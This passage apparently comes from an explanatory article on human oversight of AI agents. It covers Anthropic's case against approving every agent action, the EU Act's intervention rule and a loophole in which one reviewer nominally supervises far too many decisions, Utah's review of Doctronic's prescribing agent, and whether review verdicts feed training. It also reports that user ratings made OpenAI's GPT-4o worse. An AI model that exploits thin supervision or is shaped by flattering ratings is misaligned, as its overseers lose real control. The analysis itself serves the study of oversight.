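Anthropic argues against rules that would require people to approve every action, saying they would cause delay without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic sells agents and so benefits from lighter rules, but its own test of approval requests supports the argument. The Act mostly avoids the problem by requiring that people be able to intervene. This flexibility means a deployer could assign one trained person to supervise far more decisions than anyone can follow, and argue that it has complied.

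### Where the verdicts go

Utah uses reviewers' verdicts to measure the agent and to stop individual renewals. The state has also used its oversight to narrow what the agent may do. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that several medicines, including one for irregular heartbeats, came off the list after safety concerns.

It is less clear whether Doctronic uses the verdicts to train the agent. In its proposal, the company promises "feedback loops that incorporate clinical outcomes into AI training protocols", and Oskowitz's remark about tuning suggests that it intends to use the reviews. But tuning could mean only changing the rule for when the agent refers a case. Nobody has published a before-and-after comparison that would show what the agent learned.

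Anthropic's study used its classifications only for measurement. A user who interrupts Claude Code with a correction changes the work in progress, but the study doesn't trace any effect on later versions of the model. The EU's rules concern monitoring and intervention, and leave it to the provider whether to retrain.

Google's notice to Gemini users comes closest to linking human review with training, because it listed improving Google's AI models as one purpose of the review. Google didn't report how much the reviewers' work changed those models. The clearest documented use of human verdicts in training is still OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, which used quick ratings from users, and those ratings helped make the model worse.
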